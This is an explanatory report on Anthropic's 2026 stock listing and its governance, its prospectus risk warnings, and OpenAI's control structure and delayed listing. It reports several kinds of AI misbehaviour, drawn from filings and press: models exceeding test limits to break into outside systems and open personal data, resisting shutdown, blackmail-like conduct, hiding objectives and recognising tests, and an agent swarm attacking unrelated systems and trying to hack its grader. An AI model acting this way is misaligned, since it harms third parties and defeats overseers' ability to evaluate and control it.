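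Because the trust's design was experimental, Anthropic included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Outsiders could not tell how easy such a change would be, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

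Anthropic's charter later became available, but it addressed only part of the criticism. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the charter contains a "Transfer Approval Threshold" that affects changes to the trust's shares, and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust would come from the unseen agreement.

In February 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. In September Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve 50.1% voting control for its co-founders, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

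On 7 October, three weeks before the public filing, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors. Anthropic had by then been telling the public for three years that the trust protected its mission, and checking that claim required both documents.

### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% is not enough to take away the trust's share. Under Delaware law, the board must generally approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. A class of shares also gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust could therefore block an amendment removing its share, either through its directors or by voting the share itself, unless the charter already provided another way to end its rights.

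The charter that loops examined in October gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required a supermajority of several classes and the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that the listing lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That fits Business Standard's September report that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes the Class E shares as carrying a vote on "specified protections".

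Mowshowitz's summary gives no percentages, and the cover of the filing says only that Class E holders vote on "certain limited matters". The percentage of employees the founders need matters because a popular chief executive could probably win over half of them in a week, but a determined minority of safety staff could stop the founders if they needed nine-tenths.

If the rules still allow a supermajority of the general vote to change the trust, outside investors could no longer end it by themselves, because everyone other than the founders would together have only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would start with 50.1%. If the threshold were 75%, they would need another 24.9 points, or about half of all Class A votes. At 85%, they would need about 70% of Class A votes.

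Legal scholars disagree with the trust's critics about whether an override is a flaw. In June, Fortune (2026) discussed the subject with the legal scholar Jesse Fried and described a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. According to the paper, the key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

An override protects against trustees who choose their own successors and could become incompetent or use their power for purposes that nobody agreed to. Investors are more willing to fund a company that has this protection. But those who can remove the trust also have a reason to do so when it makes an expensive decision for safety, which is when the public most needs it. Moving the power from investors to founders and employees helps a little, because many of them joined Anthropic for its mission, but they also own a lot of its stock and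 could lose money from such a decision.

### Public shareholders oppose a delay

Suppose the board delays a new model by six months because of a safety concern. The shares fall 25%, from $83 to about $62, and the company loses roughly $375 billion in market value. Every Class A holder other than the founders then votes to replace the three directors in the general seats.

Public shareholders would lose a vote against the founders if the founders voted together. Class A shares carry 49.9% of the vote, and the founders own some of those shares, leaving everyone else with at most about 43%. If the founders deadlocked, public shareholders could win three board seats, but the trust's four directors could still outvote them and keep the delay in place.

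Shareholders could also sue the directors for failing to balance their duties as directors of a public benefit corporation, but the suit would probably fail if the directors had considered the matter properly.

The lower share price would do more to change minds. To raise another $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 800 million shares instead of 600 million. Employees' savings would shrink, and some might leave for a competitor. But the company would have about $248 billion in cash after the listing, so it could wait a long time before it had to sell more stock.

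A low share price could also attract a buyer. The law professor Stavros Gadinis sees public benefit status as protection against high offers. Anthropic hardly needs that protection yet, because its founders could normally vote down a sale with their 50.1% of the vote, but it will matter more after that majority lapses.

### The trust's directors want a delay and the founders do not

If the four directors elected by the trust vote for the six-month delay and the three in the general seats vote against it, the delay passes. The founders cannot remove the four directors, since that power generally belongs to the trust. If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the four could dismiss him as chief executive, although the founders could keep him on the board.

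If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would instead be tied three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the present charter has the same rule, Amodei could release the model. In the months after Kreps left, the trust had the right to fill a majority of the board's seats, but the directors it had chosen were not a majority of those in office.

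Even with a full board, the founders would need to change only one director's mind. They would also know more about the model than most of the people they were trying to persuade. If persuasion failed, they could threaten to leave or ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days after nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School took this as evidence that unusual governance cannot cancel out the profit motive, because investors and staff with money at stake have their own power. Anthropic's structure is better at limiting investors' control, but it also gives staff a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not need to get Altman reinstated.

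The trust probably has the most influence when a disagreement develops slowly. Over several years, it can choose directors who ask for evidence before each release, and the founders may prefer satisfying them to starting a public fight. In an open conflict over one valuable model, I expect the founders would win more often than the four-to-three split suggests.

The trust's directors could also outvote Amodei, and ultimately replace him, if he wanted a costly pause and they thought it unnecessary. The trustees have no financial reason to want that, but the structure gives the trust power over the board without requiring it to take any particular view of how dangerous AI is.

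### What the founders have promised to give away

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, a founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, of which the founder would keep about $4 billion. Ya Libnan reports that Dario Amodei was paid nearly $18 million in 2025, so his shares matter far more to him financially than his pay.

If a cautious delay lowered the share price by 10%, each founder's holding would lose about $2 billion in value. Because of the pledge, four-fifths of that loss, or $1.6 billion, would come out of future donations, and the other $400 million would come out of the founder's own wealth.

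The pledge may not make the founders less interested in the share price. Someone with $4 billion gains very little from another billion, so greed may have been a weak motive to begin with. The benefit of giving more to charity falls more slowly. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1.6 billion could save 320,000 people. A founder who takes the pledge seriously therefore has a generous reason to want a high share price, and might find it easier to act on than a selfish one.

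Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gives the company as a whole a similar incentive to keep its share price up. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, about 5% of the company, worth around $70 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall from that price would leave the fund with about $7 billion less to give away. The fund has no say in board elections, because its shares carry no general vote.

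The founders can donate stock without necessarily losing power. Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share would keep its 50.1% even if they gave away 98% of their stock. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

The founders would have the least reason to worry about the share price if they gave their pledged shares to charities early and the charities sold them promptly. A later fall in the price would then not reduce the donation, so the founders would no longer have to weigh a safety delay against it. If the founders keep the pledged shares for years, or the charities hold on to them, the conflict remains. Even with early gifts and prompt sales, the founders would still have the ordinary ambition to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google.

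## What Anthropic told investors and the public about AI risk

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic described the dangers of AI to investors in its prospectus and to the public in two essays in which Dario Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. The prospectus and the essays cover mostly the same dangers, but they differ on how pressing those dangers are and what Anthropic would do about them.

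### Warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges that people within it share this concern.

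*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents. Length alone proves little, but the filing also describes things Anthropic's models have already done.

Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have resisted shutdown and behaved in ways that resemble blackmail.

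Anthropic admits that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Both problems make it harder for investors to rely on a later announcement that a new model passed its safety tests.

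Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.

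In August, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 2 November it added a stronger warning to its prospectus, saying it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (quoted in Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve.

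This acceleration is also part of the business plan. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors are therefore funding progress towards full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic had warned in *When AI builds itself*, a report from June, that this might increase the risk of humans losing control.

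### What safety costs the business

Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes for money with computing power and expensive staff. The Straits Times reports that the company called the returns on this spending unclear and didn't disclose the amount.

Anthropic had said elsewhere that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. If research took half of all its compute, as in the round-number example Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel, safety's share of the third-quarter compute bill would be about $300 million. This is only a rough illustration, because that week may not be typical and the figure leaves out salaries.

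Anthropic said that new models increase usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It also said it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy AI. Both can be true, but delaying a release reduces sales immediately, years before a reputation for safety would increase them.

### What people at Anthropic said in public

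Three months before the essays, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from a pause. It said that several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" would have to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out.

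Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared that weekend and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

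The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

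In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

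### Comparing the two accounts

| Question | In the prospectus | In public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is disaster? | Advanced AI "could" pose existential risks. The warnings quoted in the press give no probability. | Nolan reports Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. |
| Would Anthropic slow down alone? | Frequent releases are part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz finds that it would not pace development by itself. | Anthropic accepts evaluators alone, but wants limits on the pace of progress to cover everyone. |
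| What would it give up? | Safety work uses scarce money and its returns are unclear. | Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead before. |

Anthropic says in its prospectus that AI is dangerous if it lacks enough safeguards. That would be just as true if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in a million, so readers also need to know how likely catastrophe is.

Amodei's November essay contains a possible defence for leaving out a number. He rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed, random probability and argues that developers can make the risk very small if they choose well. On this view, 10% to 25% is a guess about both human behaviour and the technology. Investors would still find that guess useful, especially from someone who helps decide how one of the main developers behaves.

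**Slowing down alone.** On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a broader promise, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them. He added that neither commercial nor political pressure would change this.

This promise can be consistent with Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone. Suppose Anthropic has a model that it considers safe to release but that would help it build a much stronger successor within weeks. The promise would allow the company to go ahead once it was confident that each system was safe. The proposed speed limit would make it wait, but Anthropic has not clearly promised to wait for long if its competitors do not.

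Some critics doubt that Anthropic's voluntary commitments will last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an accusation that the company quietly removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to plan for pauses. Ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release was consistent with the essay, which said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows how little effect the proposal had by then.

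The September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible if every developer slows down, but a company that slows down alone would lose sales. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept growing at its third-quarter pace, a delay that stopped growth for one quarter would lose it about $8 billion in sales. It could afford that with $248 billion in cash, provided that customers came back.

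Anthropic's statements to investors and the public differ most on AI that builds AI. Amodei wrote in September that developers must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes it as essential to the company. A long unilateral delay would therefore threaten Anthropic's business plan as well as a few months of sales.

### How the essays fit the quiet period

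Both essays appeared while Anthropic was going public. The first came about six weeks before the public filing on 26 October.

This timing may have brought the September essay under the rule that lets companies speak publicly more than 30 days before filing. As the rule requires, Amodei did not mention the share offering when he set out the danger and the three-step plan. But Anthropic probably could not have counted on this exception. On 9 September, State of AI reported that the company expected to file publicly in about three weeks, and the filing was delayed only later. The rule also requires reasonable steps to stop the material from spreading during the 30 days before filing, and the essay was still on Amodei's website in November.

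The exception for factual business information does not fit well either, because it excludes forecasts, and the essay predicted what AI swarms might do within a year. Anthropic's lawyers would have had a better argument that the essay was not an offer, because it asked governments to restrict the company's main product.

The rules gave Anthropic less freedom in what it could say in the November essay, because the company had already filed publicly. If the essay had been an offer, Anthropic would generally have had to file it. Companies also usually stay cautious for 25 days after trading begins, while dealers must still provide buyers with the prospectus, so publishing on any day in November carried some legal risk.

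Press reports on the essays do not mention Anthropic filing either one with the SEC or explain how its lawyers cleared them. Google dealt with its founders' *Playboy* interview by printing it in the prospectus. Anthropic had less need to do that because its risk factors already included many of the same points, though in less urgent language.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

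The wording partly supports this criticism. In September, State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory trouble, damaged reputation and liability, and they often did. Anthropic warns, for example, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could harm its business.

However, a risk factor has to explain how investors could lose money, so Anthropic had to describe some of the dangers of AI in financial terms. It also disclosed intrusions by its own models and doubts about its own tests, which a company trying to sound normal might have wanted to hide. The most useful thing it left out is probably Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic does warn that its safeguards may be inadequate, but that admits less than Hubinger did.

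The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's June report. It agreed that Anthropic was right to issue a warning, but said the company had understated the risks and how hard they would be to control.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Other critics think Anthropic exaggerates. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing charge of "doom marketing", or presenting a product as so good that it is dangerous. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the June proposal was not a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

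State of AI disputed some people's claim that Coxon's resignation was a stunt ahead of the listing. It argued that no underwriter selling shares in a company worth perhaps $2 trillion wants the company's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such messages. This is a good argument about Coxon and Hubinger, but it applies less well to Amodei's essays, which presented Anthropic as the responsible company with a solution.

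Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a company as rich as Anthropic relatively little, but they could be a serious burden for a new competitor. Limits on the pace of progress could also help whichever company is ahead when the limits begin. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

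Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had long supported regulation even though this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. This record does not answer the charge, since a company can support the same rules for both selfish and unselfish reasons. Better replies are that the proposed speed limit would restrict research Anthropic says it needs to stay competitive, and that the rules are aimed at frontier developers, so a small company far behind the leaders might escape most of them. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also responded favourably to the September essay, though both run companies among the leaders.

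Karpf makes a different argument, which holds even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. The November essay partly meets this objection by asking for legislation and government power over risky training. How much a law would help depends on its details, because one that relied on evaluators chosen and paid by the developers would leave them with much of the control.

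### What Anthropic's positions have cost

Anthropic's most expensive dispute began when it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because these purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said all federal agencies had been told to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which marks it as a danger to national security.

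Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic told investors the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Shareholders therefore bear some of the cost when a chief executive angers the government, even if a court later rules that the government broke the law. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Amodei's personal reputation among the risks that stood out.

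The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

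On 12 November, six days before Anthropic priced its shares, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit citing company leaders' own warnings. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

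Anthropic's candour did not cause all of this. The Pentagon dispute arose over how the government could use Claude, though the district court treated it partly as a matter of speech. The FTC also investigated OpenAI, and the nonprofits also sued Google and Meta, so saying less might not have kept Anthropic out of trouble.

Anthropic's warnings do not seem to have deterred investors. The company sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its planned range. Investors who fear human extinction cannot protect themselves by buying shares in a supermarket instead, so smaller disasters should matter more to the share price. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any AI developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. These would hurt an AI company much more than a supermarket.

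### Share wealth and what staff can say

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's September essay links to the letter's website and uses the letter's name for the policy. Staff had publicly made the case before their chief executive did, and signing together probably made it safer for each of them.

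Coxon's resignation was a more personal risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had also resigned in February, with a letter saying the world was in peril. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) responded to Coxon and Hubinger with a parody prospectus, in which the company warned that its employees could post freely on social media and might leave if it stopped them. Anthropic does face this problem, because it recruits people who take extinction seriously and now needs shareholders to stay calm when those people talk about it.

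The listing gave these employees a lot of money to lose. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or roughly $17 million if the estimate includes the seven founders' stakes. Many will have much less. If a public warning lowered the share price by 1%, employees would together lose about $2.3 billion, so they would have a reason to discourage one another from speaking.

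Wealth can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which would be worth $1.7 million to $4.4 million for someone with an average stake. Someone with that much money can afford to resign and speak out. Employees with unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving, have a stronger reason to stay quiet.

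Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a fight over whether to delay a model. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block the dissolution, even if everyone else wanted to dissolve the trust to protect the share price.

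Once a company is listed, its lawyers will want to review more of what staff say, because an employee who posts about an unreported safety incident may reveal information that could move the share price. But SEC rules forbid companies to stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. If Anthropic's prospectus misdescribed a danger that its researchers knew about, they could take the evidence to the SEC without posting it online.

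Coxon and Hubinger both spoke before the listing, when there was no public share price to react. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic after the filing became imminent, which suggests that the company tolerated at least some alarming speech at an awkward time. Anthropic will face a harder test when an employee contradicts it about a particular model just before release and its shares fall the same day.

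## Why OpenAI postponed its listing, and who controls it

OpenAI announced a confidential filing with the SEC a week after Anthropic announced its own in June 2026, but it now expects to list in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of the company that would sell the shares. OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice to raise money, each time giving investors a larger claim on its profits.

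### From a charity to a company with shares

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware corporation without stock, according to its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015). It had no shares to sell, so it relied on donors, who pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million. Its charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity.

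In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit above that cap would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors would therefore gain nothing more from the most extreme successes, where the dangers might also be greatest. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in total.

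By 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap and the nonprofit's control. That December it proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. But under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, alongside one in California. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

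Investors pressed for a deal throughout. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, SoftBank had promised $40 billion, and half of it depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations.

The recapitalisation, which replaced the old profit shares with ordinary stock, took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The recapitalisation also ended the profit cap and the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that count as AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion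 of Microsoft's cloud services.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, warns that the warrant could make the nonprofit favour speed when the public needs caution. The stake itself has a similar effect, because the Foundation has less money to give away if OpenAI's shares fall. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, lose nothing if Anthropic's shares fall.

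### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's six-member board had complete legal authority over the business, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned.

The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would have given many employees a chance to turn their shares into cash, but Altman's dismissal put it in doubt. Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for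 the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The board lost because the company would have had little left without its staff. Money was not the employees' only motive, since many liked Altman and the directors never gave them a detailed explanation. The episode is also an imperfect test of how staff would respond to a safety decision. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Directors who could point to a specific dangerous model might keep the support of more staff.

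The recapitalisation did little to prevent a repeat. Because Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, employees who moved there could continue much of their work. A listing would change employees' incentives. They would no longer depend on a single private sale to get cash, but they could see within minutes how much money a board decision had cost them.

### How the Foundation controls the company

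The Foundation holds Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. They give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling the company, and issuing most new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

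Other shareholders have one check on the Foundation. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, its original 26% meant that about 90% of all other shares had to vote for removal, which was impossible without Microsoft. Later share sales have made removal slightly easier. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake in September at close to $200 billion, or about 23% of the company at its March valuation, so about 87% of the other shares would now be enough. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements.

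A more serious weakness is that the boards of the Foundation and the company have nearly the same members. Altman sits on both, so he helps choose the people who supervise him. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two directors who joined both boards in July run banks that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs BNY.

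The attorneys general required the OpenAI Foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board by October 2026. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the first. The Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI. Both can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. Christiano said publicly in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, so the Foundation now has at least one director unlikely to play down the danger.

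### The power to stop a release

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, according to OpenAI (2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation, and Altman is no longer on it. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The company's charter supports the committee by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary PBC have to balance the two. An investor who sued OpenAI's board over money lost to a safety delay would therefore have a weaker case than one who sued Anthropic's. The attorneys general can also take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting the mission, a form of public oversight that Anthropic does not face.

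There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, though it may also mean that the delays were short or did little harm to OpenAI's business.

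The committee's limits became clearer in July, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain describes several missed chances to intervene in the months before the attack. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

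A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. The committee's authority also covers development, but its part-time members can act only on what they hear about. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

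It is also unclear how far the committee's authority extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or said how it defines "safety and security". If managers classify a decision as commercial, the rule about ignoring profits may not apply.

### Which powers would survive a listing

The agreement with California does not end the Foundation's powers when the company lists. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

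| Power | Legal basis | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all directors | Class N shares | The Foundation gives up the shares or agrees to change their rights |
| Directors ignore profit on safety matters | Company charter | The company defines "safety" narrowly |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Unpublished contract and a 2024 board resolution | The Foundation and the company change the terms |
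| State attorneys general supervise | Charity law and agreements with both states | The Foundation loses its role, or officials stop enforcing the terms |

California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a cut in its Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to sue but no automatic veto.

OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, since one holder chooses all its directors, but it has promised California not to use the main exemptions available to such companies. Most of its directors will be independent, and only independent directors will sit on its pay and nominating committees. These terms are stricter than those SpaceX or Anthropic accepted, although OpenAI's own board decides who counts as independent.

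The greater danger comes as a company prepares to list, when it usually rewrites its charter. SoftBank used its investment to demand a simpler structure in 2025, and underwriters could argue that investors would pay more for shares if the Foundation had less power. Such a change would need the Foundation's consent, but the Foundation would also profit from a higher share price.

Investors may also object to a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company had to adopt. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A prospectus would have to explain that the company might assist a rival. *Not For Private Gain* notes that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

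OpenAI has said little about this. *Our structure* states that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", but does not discuss a listing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that the Foundation and the committee would keep their powers. The draft prospectus should show whether they will, but it remains confidential.

### How the listing slipped to 2027

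Altman said in autumn 2025 that a listing was OpenAI's "most likely path" because it needed so much capital. In March 2026 private investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk's lawsuit, which could have undone the restructuring, failed in May because the jury found he had sued too late.

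OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June. Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* mentions an earlier report that the company was aiming to list in September. But OpenAI said in its statement that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Two days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported Altman's message to employees.

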